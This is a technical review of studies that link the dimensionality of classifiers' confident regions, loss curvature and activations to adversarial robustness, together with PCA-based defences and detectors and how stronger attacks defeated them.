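The ellipsoid model suggests that high-dimensional confident regions make a network easy to fool. If so, more robust networks should have lower-dimensional ones. In March 2026, Salvatore and colleagues tested this prediction on 18 trained CIFAR-10 networks and found a clear trend in the predicted direction. The strength of this trend as evidence about the cause of adversarial examples depends on how they sampled the regions and on the confidence threshold that defines them.

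### Sampling a million confident images

Salvatore and colleagues chose a confidence threshold of 0.9 because it roughly matches the networks' average accuracy on clean test images. They collected a million images by running their gradient search from random noise, and estimated the dimension with the participation ratio and 2NN.

On CIFAR-10, a million images are enough to estimate the participation ratio, which levels off as the sample nears that size. The 2NN estimate is still growing at that point, roughly with the logarithm of the sample size. The networks rank in the same order at every sample size, so comparisons between them are more reliable than the values themselves.

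All 18 networks come from RobustBench. One had ordinary training and has a robust accuracy of 0%. The other 17 had some form of robustness training, and the best of them, by Bartoldson and colleagues, has a robust accuracy of almost 74%. Salvatore and colleagues left out networks with gradient masking, which would have made the search much slower.

For some networks, mostly the more robust ones, the search needed momentum or random noise added to its steps, or a switch to Adam, an optimiser that adapts the step size for each coordinate. It failed completely for the dog class in one robust network and the horse class in the network of Bartoldson and colleagues. A region that the search cannot find is probably small or remote, so leaving it out may make the most robust network's average dimension look too high. Noise added during a search also spreads the samples out. Both effects would weaken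 the reported trend, so they can't explain it.

### From 3,000 dimensions to 250

| Set of images | Robust accuracy of the network | Participation ratio | 2NN estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural photographs of one class | (none) | about 10 | about 20 |
| Confident regions of the normally trained network | 0% | about 3,000 | at least 500 |
| Confident regions of a network with fast adversarial training | 43.21% | 1,397 (dog) to 3,016 (frog) | at least 295 (dog), at least 470 (frog) |
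| Confident regions of the most robust networks, average | above 70% | about 250 | at least 150 |

The normally trained network classifies 94.78% of clean test images correctly, but its confident regions spread over nearly all 3,072 available directions. Even the most robust networks have confident regions with 25 times the participation ratio of natural photographs.

The third row of the table fits poorly with the claim that robustness requires a low-dimensional region. That network resists attacks on 43% of test images, but its frog region has about the same participation ratio as the regions of a network with no robustness. Most of the fall in dimension seems to come at higher levels of robust accuracy. It would help to know how well this network resists attacks on frog images compared with other classes. Salvatore and colleagues plot the dimension of each class against the robust accuracy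 of the whole network, so their figures cannot show whether the lower-dimensional classes within a network are also harder to attack.

Nearly all the sampled images look like noise, including every one shown from the network with 43% robust accuracy. But a few regions with unusually low dimension produced recognisable animals. In a network with 71.07% robust accuracy, these were the horse, dog and deer regions, with participation ratios of 140, 133 and 80. In another, with 60.04%, they were the dog and horse regions, at 307 and 289. The search started from noise and depended only on the network's output, so it didn't have to produce anything a person would recognise. This is probably the study's best evidence that low dimension is associated with something like human perception, though it rests on a handful of classes and the researchers' judgement of what is recognisable.

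The samples' covariance matrices are less encouraging. As robustness increases, the variances spread over a wider range, because the region becomes thinner in some directions than in others. But natural photographs have almost no variance in many directions, with eigenvalues below one millionth, and no network's region has a comparable tail of tiny eigenvalues. Salvatore and colleagues also took the main directions that account for 90% of the variance among photographs and compared them with the same number of main directions in each confident region. The overlap was no greater than chance for standard networks and only slightly greater for the most robust ones. The regions of robust networks have therefore contracted, but mostly not onto the directions in which photographs vary.

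### How far the search travels

The second prediction concerns the squared Euclidean distance between the starting noise and the first confident image. This distance is close to zero for the highest-dimensional regions and rises to about 600 for the lowest-dimensional ones. For comparison, the average squared distance between two random noise images is 512.

These distances are upper bounds, because gradient ascent may not find the nearest confident image, and for robust networks the bounds are probably loose. Pixel values in CIFAR-10 have a standard deviation of about 0.25 on the 0 to 1 scale, which puts a typical photograph at a squared distance of about 450 from a noise image. If a network is more than 90% confident about one typical photograph of a truck, the squared distance from the noise to its truck region is less than 600.

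Attackers start from photographs, so a distance measured from noise might have little to do with robustness. Salvatore and colleagues address this objection by repeating the search for the truck class from photographs of the other classes. The two distances correlate strongly across networks, and the distance from photographs is always slightly smaller. This answers the objection well for distance, but they did not report the dimension of the samples they reached from photographs, and that dimension depends heavily on the starting point.

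### ImageNet and CLIP

The same trend appears in larger images. On ImageNet, Salvatore and colleagues sampled nine classes in 13 networks with at least 70% clean accuracy, and lowered the confidence threshold to 0.8. Samples from a standard ResNet-50 had a participation ratio above 130,000 out of a possible 150,528, while photographs of a single class had a ratio of about 20. Among the robust networks, the ratio falls and the distance from noise grows as robust accuracy rises. Samples from the lower-dimensional regions contain textures and parts of objects, but not whole recognisable scenes.

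The tests also included CLIP, a model trained to match images with text. CLIP has one encoder for images and another for text, and both produce vectors in the same space. The cosine similarity between an image's vector and a description's vector, which is 1 when they point the same way, indicates how well the image fits the description. The confident region of a prompt such as "a photo of a bedroom" is the set of images whose similarity to it is at least 0.6. For small images of 3,072 numbers, the regions for "cat" and "truck" had participation ratios of about 2,650. At CLIP's normal image size, the regions for several kinds of scene had ratios above 135,000.

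The confident regions for a string of random letters and for meaningful prompts had statistically indistinguishable dimensions, and samples from both looked like noise. The size of the region evidently does not depend on the concept the prompt describes.

The threshold of 0.6 is also far above the score of any ordinary image. Photographs that fit a vague prompt score about 0.3, and white noise scores about 0.25. Salvatore and colleagues set the threshold high to exclude images that only weakly resemble the prompt, but it also excludes most real photographs of bedrooms. They are therefore comparing photographs with images that CLIP scores much higher than any normal photograph.

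### What the participation ratio says about size

Salvatore and colleagues argue that volume typically grows exponentially with dimension, so a network must confidently recognise exponentially more images than a person does. They also write that a 3,000-dimensional region fills nearly all of image space, but the measurements establish neither claim.

Strictly speaking, all of these regions have 3,072 dimensions, whatever the network. The participation ratio measures only how evenly the samples spread, so it stays the same if the whole set shrinks. A cube with sides of 0.1 has a participation ratio of 3,072 but takes up only 10⁻³⁰⁷² of image space. A network that is more than 90% confident that an image shows a cat cannot also be more than 90% confident that it shows a truck, so the ten classes' regions do not overlap, and on average each fills at most a tenth of image space. The regions can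 still pass close to every image, as a thin sheet folded many times can pass close to every point in a room, and an attacker could then reach them with a small change to the image.

The comparison with people has a similar problem. The figure of 10 describes photographs in a dataset, but the set of all images that a person would call a truck is much larger. It includes trucks with a little noise on every pixel, which already gives it the full dimension in the strict sense. Its participation ratio can also be high. Suppose we shrink photographs of trucks to 16 × 16 pixels, place each in the centre of a 32 × 32 image and fill the surroundings with new random noise for each image. If the pixels inside the photographs vary as much as usual in CIFAR-10, the collection has a participation ratio of about 230, close to the value for the most robust networks. Anyone who can still make out the trucks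 would classify all of these images correctly.

A single strong direction can also greatly lower the participation ratio. If we take pure noise images and make each one slightly lighter or darker overall, with a standard deviation of 0.073 (about 19 of the 255 grey levels), the ratio drops from 3,072 to about 250. The images still vary as freely as before in the other 3,071 directions, so a participation ratio of 250 does not mean that only 250 directions remain. The change in the robust networks probably involves more than one direction, because their 2NN estimates also fall, from at least 500 to about 150, and a change in brightness would hardly affect those estimates.

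### Samples that inherit the dimension of their starting noise

The most serious problem is that the search hardly moves from its starting point when the network is a standard one, because a tiny change is enough to make such a network confident. Uniform noise has a variance of 1/12 in each of 3,072 directions, or 256 in total. If the searches cover an average squared distance of 1, they can lower the participation ratio only to about 2,750, even if every sample moves along the same line. With shorter moves, the ratio stays closer to 3,072. The procedure must therefore assign a standard network a very high dimension.

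Pure noise with no search at all would in fact give almost the same numbers. For N independent noise images with D coordinates, the participation ratio comes out at about

D / (1 + D/N)

because a finite sample never looks perfectly even. With a million images, this is about 3,063 for CIFAR-10 and 130,800 for ImageNet, against reported values of about 3,000 and just over 130,000. (CLIP's 135,000 is higher than a million independent samples could give for any set of images of that size, so it presumably comes from a larger sample or a corrected estimate.) The covariance analysis agrees. The variances for standard networks cluster in a narrow peak around 0.1, close to the 0.083 of the starting noise, and the samples have the flat frequency spectrum of white noise. The gibberish result in CLIP also makes sense if most of the measured dimension comes from the starting images.

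The participation ratio should then depend heavily on where the searches start. Images of one uniform colour vary in only three directions, the amounts of red, green and blue. If each search started from such an image and tiny changes were again enough, the samples would have a participation ratio of about 3. For the same network, class and threshold, starting from photographs would give a ratio close to that of the photographs themselves.

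Long searches, however, do not automatically lower the participation ratio. If a robust network's searches all travelled far but ended in unrelated places, the samples could remain as spread out as the noise. The value of 250 for robust networks therefore shows that searches from very different starting images end up varying mainly in a limited set of directions. The value for standard networks mostly shows that a confident image of any class lies very close to every noise image.

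That weakness is important, but it is a form of adversarial vulnerability, measured at noise images instead of photographs. The reported correlation therefore largely shows that networks robust to perturbations of photographs are also robust to perturbations of noise. This is useful to know, since adversarial training perturbs only photographs, but it is weaker evidence that the dimension of the region causes the vulnerability.

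### An earlier measurement from photographs

Standard networks also have high-dimensional regions when the measurement starts from photographs. Fort, Cubuk and colleagues (2022), in *What does a deep neural network confidently perceive?*, estimated the dimension of a region without sampling all of it. They took a training image from a different class, chose a random d-dimensional flat section through it, and searched only within that section for an image that the network would assign to the target class. In a D-dimensional space, two flat sets in general position meet when their dimensions add up to at least D, as a line and a plane do in three dimensions. So if the search starts to succeed at section dimension d, the region behaves like a flat set of dimension D − d.

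Fort and colleagues usually counted a search as successful when the probability of the target class reached 50%. For a ResNet with more than 90% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, fewer than 72 random directions were enough in every class, so each region had an effective dimension above 3,000. Starting the search from noise cannot explain this result.

Fort and colleagues, however, found the opposite trend across networks. More accurate networks, and those more robust to data corruption, had higher-dimensional regions. The two studies do not strictly contradict each other, because robustness to corruptions such as blur or random noise, which are not chosen to fool the network, differs from robustness to an attacker. The studies also use different thresholds and measures of dimension. Stanislav Fort and Surya Ganguli worked on both, but the 2026 paper does not cite the earlier one or explain why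 the trends are opposite.

Like the other method, the 2022 measure depends on both a region's size and its distance from the starting image. It counts the directions in which the region is long compared with that distance. For a ball of radius r centred at a distance R, the effective dimension is about D(r/R)², so doubling R cuts it to a quarter.

### One threshold for networks with different confidence

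Robust networks tend to be less confident than standard ones, as *Robust Models are less Over-Confident* (2022) reports. In ImageNet experiments by Salvatore and colleagues, robust networks gave 60 to 70% confidence to images they classified correctly, while standard networks often gave 85% or more. A threshold of 0.8 or 0.9 therefore includes many ordinary photographs for a standard network but only inputs that produce an unusually strong response for a robust one. A stricter threshold can only shrink a region, and it lengthens the search from noise. This difference in confidence alone may explain some of the difference in measured dimension.

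A network's confident region can shrink without any change in its robustness. A classifier computes a score for each class and converts the scores into probabilities. If we halve all the scores, the highest score is still the highest, so the predicted labels and the true robust accuracy don't change. But with two classes, an input that had 90% confidence now has 75%, and only inputs that originally had at least 98.8% still reach the 90% threshold.

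Architecture can shift confidence in a similar way. *Robust Models are less Over-Confident* suggests that replacing the activation function or the downsampling method changes how well a robust network's confidence matches its accuracy. The 18 networks differ in components like these as well as in their training.

The trend still holds in the ImageNet experiments at a threshold of 0.8, which partly addresses this objection. But 0.8 is above the usual confidence of the robust networks and comparable to that of the standard ones. A fairer test would give each network its own threshold, such as its median confidence on correctly classified test images. Robust networks would then have larger regions than reported, and probably higher participation ratios, though it is hard to guess by how much. Given the gap between 3,000 and 250, I expect some of the trend would remain.

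### What the correlation leaves open

Salvatore and colleagues point out that nobody trained any of these networks to reduce the dimension of its confident regions. They take the trend as support for their explanation and suggest that other training methods could reduce the dimension directly. The networks also differ in size, architecture and training data, and the most robust one used 300 million synthetic images. With 18 networks, it is hard to separate these influences.

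The size of the input gradients is a plausible common cause of higher robust accuracy and lower measured dimension. Adversarial training makes a network's output change more slowly as its input changes, so a small perturbation to a photograph does less damage. A search that starts from a noise image must also travel further to reach 90% confidence, and so can lose more of the dimension it started with. Robust accuracy and measured dimension would then move in opposite directions even if the size of the confident region had no effect on robustness.

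Some networks could also break the pattern. If we added a detector to a standard network that made it assign equal probabilities to all classes whenever an image looked like noise, a search from noise would have to travel much further, and the measured dimension would probably fall. The same attacks on photographs would still work, because photographs with small perturbations do not look like noise. Conversely, robust accuracy depends only on inputs within 8/255 of the test photographs, so a network could resist every attack there and still classify most noise images with high confidence.

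Such networks may be rare in practice, and the results from the 18 real networks suggest that ordinary adversarial training changes both properties together. To test whether one causes the other, researchers have to deliberately reduce a network's confidence away from the data and then attack it with inputs close to photographs, as some of the training experiments discussed later do.

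## Comparing networks by their activations and loss curvature

Estimates of a confident region's dimension depend on where the search starts and on the confidence threshold. Researchers can avoid both problems by measuring dimension from the curvature of the network's loss or from the activations that ordinary test images produce. The link between low dimension and robustness mostly holds with these measures. The exceptions are networks that perform well on randomly corrupted images and networks that add noise to their own activations.

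### Curvature of the loss

Khachaturov and Mullins measured each network's effective dimensionality N, which counts the directions in weight space to which the loss is sensitive. They computed N from the Hessian of the loss on test data. They used about a dozen ImageNet networks from the ResNet, ShuffleNetV2 and YOLOv8 families, and 19 networks on each of the two CIFAR datasets from the ResNet, MobileNetV2, RepVGG, ShuffleNetV2 and VGG families. To allow for differences in clean accuracy, they divided each network's accuracy under attack by its clean accuracy and called the result relative performance.

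Networks with lower N generally kept more of their accuracy under attack. The main exceptions were ResNets on ImageNet and VGG networks on CIFAR. In most other families, N fell as the networks grew. Larger networks also tended to be more robust than smaller ones of the same family, so the effect of N is hard to separate there from the effect of size.

The AutoAttack results are weaker evidence than they look because they report top-5 accuracy, which counts an image as correct if the true class is among the network's five highest scores. On CIFAR-10, random guessing would achieve 50% by this measure. AutoAttack is also designed only to change the top prediction, so a successful attack can leave the true class in the top five. The PGD results use the ordinary top-1 measure, and they show a less consistent trend on both CIFAR datasets.

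In another experiment, Khachaturov and Mullins compared ordinary training, Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training and two of its variants on ResNet18 and two wider ResNets (WRN28 and WRN34). They also added extra data and adversarial weight perturbation (AWP), which shifts the weights in a direction that raises the loss before each update. In nearly all cases, ordinary training without additions gave the highest N.

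| Average reduction in N | ResNet18 | WRN28 | WRN34 |
|---|---|---|---|
| With AWP | 24.0% | 23.2% | 19.1% |
| With AWP and extra data | 29.3% | 30.4% | 31.3% |

A straight line fitted these results well, with an R² of at least 0.73 for each architecture. Relative performance was about 5.5 percentage points higher when N was 10 points lower. For a network with 85% clean accuracy, that would correspond to an accuracy under attack of about 47.2% instead of 42.5%. Before fitting the line, Khachaturov and Mullins removed outliers, mainly poorly pre-trained models, but gave no rule for excluding them. The fit may therefore look tighter than it was.

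The reduction in N under AWP is also unsurprising. AWP trains the network to keep its loss low when the weights change, which favours a flat loss with small Hessian eigenvalues. The method therefore lowers N almost by design, whether or not a low N helps against attacks on the input.

N can change even when the network's predictions do not. If a layer feeds into batch normalisation, we can double its weights without changing the output, because the normalisation divides the factor out. The curvature along those weights, however, drops to a quarter. Eigenvalues of 100, 10 and 0.1 become 25, 2.5 and 0.025, and if the constant z in the formula for N is 1, N falls from 2.0 to 1.7. Weight decay affects the size of the weights, so networks trained with different amounts of it may differ in N for this reason alone.

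Khachaturov and Mullins say that their results do not establish a causal relationship. They point to the exceptions and to other properties that may matter, such as the flatness of the loss and the thickness of the decision boundary.

### Selective units in early layers

A study of activations comes closer to an experiment, because the researchers changed something in training other than the attack. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Linking average- and worst-case perturbation robustness via class selectivity and dimensionality*, controlled how strongly each unit responds to a single class. If μ_max is a unit's average activation for the class that activates it most, and μ_rest is its average for all other classes, its class selectivity is

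(μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

A unit with averages of 3 and 1 has a selectivity of 0.5. Leavitt and Morcos subtracted α times the network's mean selectivity from the training loss, so a positive α makes units more selective and a negative α makes them less so. For each value of α, they trained 20 copies each of a ResNet18 on Tiny ImageNet and a ResNet20 on CIFAR-10. They also trained five copies of a ResNet50.

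The measure of representation dimension was the number of principal components needed to explain 95% of the variance in a layer's activations on clean test images, divided by the total number of dimensions. More selective networks had lower-dimensional activations in roughly the first nine layers of ResNet18 and in every layer of ResNet20. The 2NN estimator gave similar results. The same networks were more robust to single-step attacks and PGD, so robustness to attack was associated with lower dimension in the early layers.

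The trend reversed for image corruptions. Making units less selective raised ResNet18's accuracy on corrupted images from 13.5% to 17%, and those networks had higher-dimensional activations. Salvatore and colleagues and Fort and colleagues found opposite trends in confident regions, and their results differ in the same way. This makes it more likely that the studies disagree because they tested different kinds of robustness.

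Leavitt and Morcos then subtracted the activations for clean images from those for perturbed ones and measured the dimension of the difference. In the early layers, adversarial perturbations spread over more directions than corruptions did, and both spread over more directions in the less selective networks. Their explanation is that when many units respond consistently to changes in the input, an attacker has more units to exploit.

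The attacks in this study were probably weak. PGD had a limit of 16/255 but a step size of only 0.0001. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, the 40 steps used in the dimension analysis can move a pixel by at most 0.004, or about 1/255, and reaching the limit would take more than 600 steps. To check for gradient masking, Leavitt and Morcos attacked the networks with adversarial images made for copies trained with α = 0. The more selective networks resisted the strongest of these images better, so masking doesn't fully explain their robustness. But images made for one network are usually less effective against another, so this check would miss many vulnerabilities.

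The experiment is better evidence that selectivity affects robustness than that dimension does. Changing α also changed the input gradients, which were smaller in the more selective networks. Smaller gradients could explain the robustness even if lower dimension had no effect, and they could also explain the trend in confident regions.

Leavitt and Morcos also found that PGD training makes units more selective, and that stronger training leaves more dead units, which never activate. A dead unit adds no variance, so adversarial training might lower a layer's measured dimension just by switching off some of its units.

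### The spread of activations under attack

In *Neural Population Geometry Reveals the Role of Stochasticity in Robust Perception*, Dapello, Feather and colleagues (2021) compared three kinds of ImageNet network based on ResNet50. The first had standard training, and the second had adversarial training with a perturbation limit of 4/255. The third kind, VOneNets, had no adversarial training, and its first layers were replaced with fixed filters modelled on the primate visual cortex, followed by random noise.

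For each class, they examined the cloud of activations that its images produce in a layer. Unlike a confident region, this cloud lies in activation space. They summarised each cloud by its width,

width = R · √D

where R is the cloud's radius and D its dimension, counting only the parts that matter for separating it from other clouds with a flat boundary. Narrower clouds are easier to separate. But a cloud with radius 1 in 16 dimensions has the same width, 4, as one with radius 2 in 4 dimensions. A change in width therefore does not show whether the dimension changed.

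Dapello and colleagues used 50 images from each of 50 classes and small perturbations of at most 1/255. In the penultimate layer, just before the final classification, attacks widened the class clouds most in the standard network, less in the VOneNets and least in the adversarially trained network. Under attack, the more robust networks had narrower clouds in this layer. This is partly to be expected, since attacks that push images across the decision boundary tend to mix the clouds of different classes.

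They also made 50 perturbed copies of each of 100 images, all within 8/255 of the original, and measured the width of the resulting cloud at each stage of the networks. Adversarial training kept this width roughly stable from layer to layer. The width grew in the standard network and in the VOneNets, even though the VOneNets are more robust than the standard network.

Dapello and colleagues suggest that noise protects a network in a different way. The noise in a VOneNet slightly changes the activations each time the network processes the same clean image, so later layers learn to cope with any perturbation that moves the activations by less than this normal variation. To test this, they trained linear classifiers to tell clean activations from attacked ones at the noisy layer. Activations under small attacks overlapped heavily with clean ones, and those under larger attacks were easier to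 tell apart. More noise hid larger attacks but also made the image classes harder to separate.

Dapello and colleagues trained a speech-recognition network with noise. When they switched the noise off for testing, the network was still more robust than one trained without noise, and its activation clouds resembled those of an adversarially trained network. With the noise on, it was even more robust, but its clouds were harder to separate. Wide clouds can therefore occur in both vulnerable and robust networks.

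Random activations give an attacker a different gradient each time, so the attacker should average several. Dapello and colleagues did this when they measured accuracy, but not when they measured the geometry of the ImageNet VOneNets. Their geometric comparison may therefore have used weaker attacks on these noisy networks, which would make the networks' class clouds look more stable than they are.

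### Seven language models from one checkpoint

Comparisons of image networks often involve networks that differ in architecture or size as well as training. Elimadi (2026), in *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way*, avoided this by continuing to train seven copies of the language model GPT-2 Small from the same checkpoint, on the same billion tokens in the same order. One copy had ordinary training, and the other six also trained against ten-step PGD attacks on the token embeddings, the vectors that represent pieces of text inside the model.

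Elimadi measured dimension by how quickly the eigenvalues of the activation covariance decay from largest to smallest. The activations came from the residual stream, the 768-number vector that each layer reads and updates. Faster decay means fewer directions hold most of the variance. For example, the participation ratio in 768 dimensions would be about 32 if the j-th eigenvalue were proportional to 1/j, and about 5 if it were proportional to 1/j^1.5.

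The decay became faster as adversarial training became stronger. An attack raised the loss by 0.362 nats (the unit of loss with natural logarithms) in the most robust model, compared with 1.642 in the ordinary copy. Lower effective dimension accompanied robustness when the architecture, starting weights and data were held fixed. This does not show that lower dimension caused the robustness, since adversarial training changed both. The most robust model's score also fell from 0.671 to 0.442 on one of the two tasks Elimadi tested, predicting years later than a given one. Some of the lost variance may have carried information that the model needed.

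A lower effective dimension may not improve robustness when something other than adversarial training produces it. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) reports that heavier weight decay lowered the effective dimension in a vision transformer, and attacks increasingly followed the pattern expected from interference between features.

### Opposite rankings on MNIST

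In *Representational Geometry as a Diagnostic for Adversarial Robustness*, Ismalej, Cloninger and Mishne (2026) report that defences can rank in opposite orders on the stability of the network's activations and on robust accuracy. They trained 48 small networks on 1,000 MNIST digits. Three had ordinary training. The other 45 were each trained against one of three single-step attacks at one of five perturbation limits, with three random seeds for each combination.

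All three attacks follow the gradient but scale it differently. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) changes every pixel by ε. The L₂ attack scales the gradient to have Euclidean length ε. The attack labeled L∞ scales the gradient to make its largest coordinate ε, so most pixels change by much less.

Ismalej and colleagues measured stability by mapping the penultimate layer's activations for clean and attacked images into the same three-dimensional space. They recorded how far the attack moved each image's point and whether the clean version was still among the ten clean points nearest to the attacked one. By these measures, the FGSM-trained networks were the most stable and the L∞-trained networks the least. But the L∞-trained networks lost the least accuracy when each network was tested against the attack used in its training.

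The attacks were far from equally strong. At the largest limit, the average FGSM perturbation had a Euclidean length of 2.63, compared with 1.50 for the L₂ attack and 0.64 for the L∞ attack. FGSM and the L∞ attack had the same limit of 32/255 per pixel, but the L∞ attack used little of what that limit allows. When all the networks face FGSM, the contradiction disappears:

| Training at the largest limit | Accuracy under its own attack | Accuracy under FGSM |
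|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 53.3% | 53.3% |
| L₂ attack | 49.9% | 48.5% |
| L∞ attack | 74.1% | 19.2% |
| Ordinary training | (none) | 3.8% |

The adversarially trained networks ranked in the same order by accuracy under FGSM as by the geometric measures. At the four larger limits, the L∞-trained networks were also the least accurate of the three adversarially trained kinds under every shared attack. Ismalej and colleagues, too, attribute the disagreement to the choice of attack. They present geometry as a way to compare networks on equal terms, but using a shared attack already does this for accuracy.

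Under FGSM at the largest limit, L∞ training reduced the movement of activations about 55% as much as FGSM training did, but it reduced the loss of accuracy only about 25% as much. Activations can therefore become a good deal more stable without the network classifying many more images correctly.

The three-dimensional map also exaggerates the disruption. For ordinary networks under FGSM at 16/255, only 25% of attacked images had their clean version among the ten nearest points on the map, compared with 87% in the original 64-dimensional activations. Single-step attacks may also overstate robust accuracy, particularly for networks trained on them. The study does not test whether dimension matters, because it measures movement rather than dimension and the map fixes the number of dimensions at three.

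### The correlations side by side

| Quantity measured | Layer or space | Direction of the correlation | Main confound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effective dimensionality of the Hessian | Weights | Lower with more robustness, except for ResNets on ImageNet and VGG on CIFAR | Network size; AWP flattens the loss directly |
| Share of components holding 95% of the variance | Early layers of ResNet18, all layers of ResNet20 | Lower with robustness to attacks, higher with robustness to corruptions | Smaller input gradients |
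| Width of activation clouds | Penultimate layer for classes, all layers for single images | Narrower with adversarial training; wider for single images in noisy networks | Width combines radius and dimension |
| Decay of the activation spectrum | Residual stream of GPT-2 Small | Faster decay, so lower effective dimension, with more robustness | Adversarial training also weakened some abilities |
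| Movement of activations under attack (not a dimension) | Three-dimensional map of the penultimate layer | Less movement with more robustness under a shared attack; opposite order when each network faces its own | Single-step attacks of unequal strength |

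## Removing input dimensions, and what stronger attacks showed

All of these comparisons measured dimension in networks that were already trained. To test whether lowering a dimension makes a network more robust, researchers have to lower it deliberately, which is easiest to do at the input. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions in which the training data vary most, called principal components. Researchers then train a classifier using only each input's coordinates along the first k components.

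### What a projection blocks

Let B be the matrix that maps an image x to its k retained components, so that the whole classifier computes g(Bx). A perturbation δ changes Bx to Bx + Bδ. Any part of δ in the discarded directions has no effect on the output, however large it is. B preserves the length of the part in the retained directions, so the projection does not weaken an attack confined to them. An attacker who knows B can treat it as the network's first layer and compute the gradient through it. That gradient lies entirely in the retained directions, so the attacker wastes no effort on the discarded ones.

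The defence can therefore help only if the original classifier was most vulnerable along the directions that the projection discards. Bhagoji, Cullina and colleagues (2017) argue in *Enhancing Robustness of Machine Learning Systems via Data Transformations* that this is often the case. Suppose two components are equally useful for telling the classes apart, but the data have a standard deviation of 10 along the first and 0.1 along the second. A linear classifier must give the second a weight 100 times as large for both to have the same influence. An attacker can then shift the score as much by moving the input 0.1 along the second component as by moving it 10 along the first. Removing the second component discards some useful information, but it also stops the attacker from changing the score with such small moves along it.

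Bhagoji and colleagues tested this on MNIST, whose images have 784 pixels, and on 561 features computed from smartphone motion sensor data. They used linear support vector machines (SVMs), which classify by a weighted sum of the inputs, and a fully connected network with two hidden layers of 100 units.

| Classifier and components kept | Attacker knows of the projection | L₂ length of perturbation | Attack success without projection | Attack success with projection |
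|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVM on MNIST, 80 | No | 0.5 | 99% | 2% |
| SVM on MNIST, 80 | Yes | 0.5 | 99% | 20% |
| Network on MNIST, 40 | Yes | 1.0 | about 65% | 29.5% |
| Network on MNIST, 40 | Yes | 1.5 | 90% | 64% |
| SVM on sensor data, 70 | Yes | 0.5 | 77% | 48% |

Clean accuracy fell by about 0.9 points for the SVM on MNIST, 0.8 points for the network and 2.3 points for the sensor data. The first two rows show how much the result depends on what the attacker knows. An attack that ignores the projection puts much of its perturbation into directions the projection discards, and it succeeds a tenth as often as an attack that accounts for the projection.

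Bhagoji and colleagues also tried keeping every component and multiplying each by its variance, so the classifier needs a much larger weight to use a low-variance component. Under a single-step attack of length 1.5, the network misclassified 72% of digits without a defence, 39% with only 40 components kept, and 34% with this rescaling. The rescaling also reduced clean accuracy by less, 0.15 points compared with 0.76. This suggests that the benefit comes from smaller effective weights on low-variance directions, and that the number of dimensions matters little in itself.

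### The re-test with a convolutional network

About a month later, Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, re-tested the projection with a strong iterative attack. They trained 26 copies of the same small network on between 9 and 784 components of MNIST and measured the average length of the shortest perturbation they could find for each. The most robust copy, trained on 25 components, needed perturbations nearly three times as long as the copy trained on all 784.

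The projection had improved a weak classifier, but almost any ordinary convolutional network with no defence was more robust than that best copy. Such a network was also more accurate, at 99.5% on clean digits.

The fully connected architecture might have explained the earlier result, so Carlini and Wagner ran a second experiment comparing networks with the same architecture. They projected each image onto the leading principal components, mapped the result back to an ordinary image, and trained a convolutional network on these images. With 25 or more components, the network reached 99% clean accuracy but was no more robust than one trained on the original images. Bhagoji and colleagues had also found only a marginal gain for a convolutional network, and suspected that PCA removes local detail that such networks need. The second experiment makes that explanation less convincing, because its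 network received ordinary images and classified them accurately.

Weights that stay near their initial values may explain the difference between the two architectures. The border pixels of MNIST images are almost always zero, so training barely changes the weights attached to them in a fully connected network. Melamed and colleagues' theorem describes the vulnerability these weights create, and a projection removes it. A convolutional network applies the same filters everywhere in the image, so training also adjusts the weights it uses at the border. Nobody seems to have tested this explanation directly.

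The fully connected result also goes against the trend in confident regions. The projection, like any linear bottleneck at the input, guarantees a high-dimensional confident region. The region here has at least 759 free directions, yet the projection made this network harder to fool.

### Detectors based on principal components

A defender can try to detect and reject adversarial inputs instead of classifying them correctly. Xiong and colleagues regard this as a weaker goal, because detecting an adversarial input doesn't reveal its correct label. Carlini and Wagner re-tested ten such proposals, including the PCA projection, and defeated all of them, although a few were noticeably harder to attack.

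Dan Hendrycks and Kevin Gimpel proposed a detector based on the observation that adversarial images vary more than natural ones along the last principal components. Carlini and Wagner reproduced this on MNIST and traced it to the border pixels. The last 74 components hold less than 10⁻³⁰ of the variance in the training set and consist mostly of those pixels. An ordinary attack changes the border slightly, and the detector picks up that change. On CIFAR-10, whose images have no blank border, Carlini and Wagner found no detectable difference between adversarial and natural images. Even on MNIST, an attacker could evade the detector by changing only the leading components.

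Another proposed detector applied PCA to the activations of successive convolutional layers and accepted an image only if a linear classifier at every layer accepted it. In the original ImageNet tests, which used an older attack, the first layer's classifier reportedly caught 80% of adversarial images with no false alarms. Against a stronger attack that was not designed to evade the detector, the first classifier caught 62% of adversarial images on MNIST while rejecting 37% of clean ones, and caught 56% on CIFAR-10 while rejecting 40%. The complete detector rejected 92% of clean images on MNIST and 98% on CIFAR-10.

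### Local intrinsic dimensionality

Ma, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing Adversarial Subspaces Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality*, proposed a detector that estimates a dimension separately for each input. In m dimensions, the volume of a ball grows as the m-th power of its radius. The number of neighbours around a point should grow at the same rate, so one can read off m from the distances to the nearest neighbours. If r₁ to r_k are the distances from x to its k nearest neighbours, in ascending order, the estimate is

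LID(x) = −1 / [ (1/k) Σ log(rᵢ / r_k) ]

For distances 1, 2, 3 and 4, this gives about 1.7. For the nearly equal distances 3.4, 3.6, 3.8 and 4, it gives about 12.5. The two-nearest-neighbour estimator uses the same principle but combines the ratios from all points into one estimate for the whole set.

Ma and colleagues expected adversarial inputs to have higher local intrinsic dimensionality. They reasoned that when an attacker pushes an image off the data manifold, its neighbours should come from several parts of the data and together span more directions.

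The detector finds the 20 images nearest to the input (30 for SVHN, a dataset of house-number photographs) in a batch of 100 normal training images. It does this with the activations of every layer, which gives 26 values for the CIFAR-10 network. A simple classifier, trained on normal, randomly perturbed and adversarial images, uses these values to decide whether the input is adversarial.

The reported measure is AUC, the probability that the detector gives a random adversarial image a higher score than a random normal or noisy one. Guessing gives 50%. Against the strongest of five attacks, the detector had an AUC of 99.2% on MNIST, 98.9% on CIFAR-10 and 97.6% on SVHN. The best combination of two earlier detectors scored 95.4%, 93.8% and 90.7%. Single-step attacks on CIFAR-10 were harder to detect, with an AUC of 82.4%.

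These results are stronger evidence about detection than about dimension. On CIFAR-10, the estimates separated adversarial from normal images only in the last few layers, most clearly at the output. If adversarial images stood out because they lie off the set of natural images, the estimates would probably differ at least slightly at the input too.

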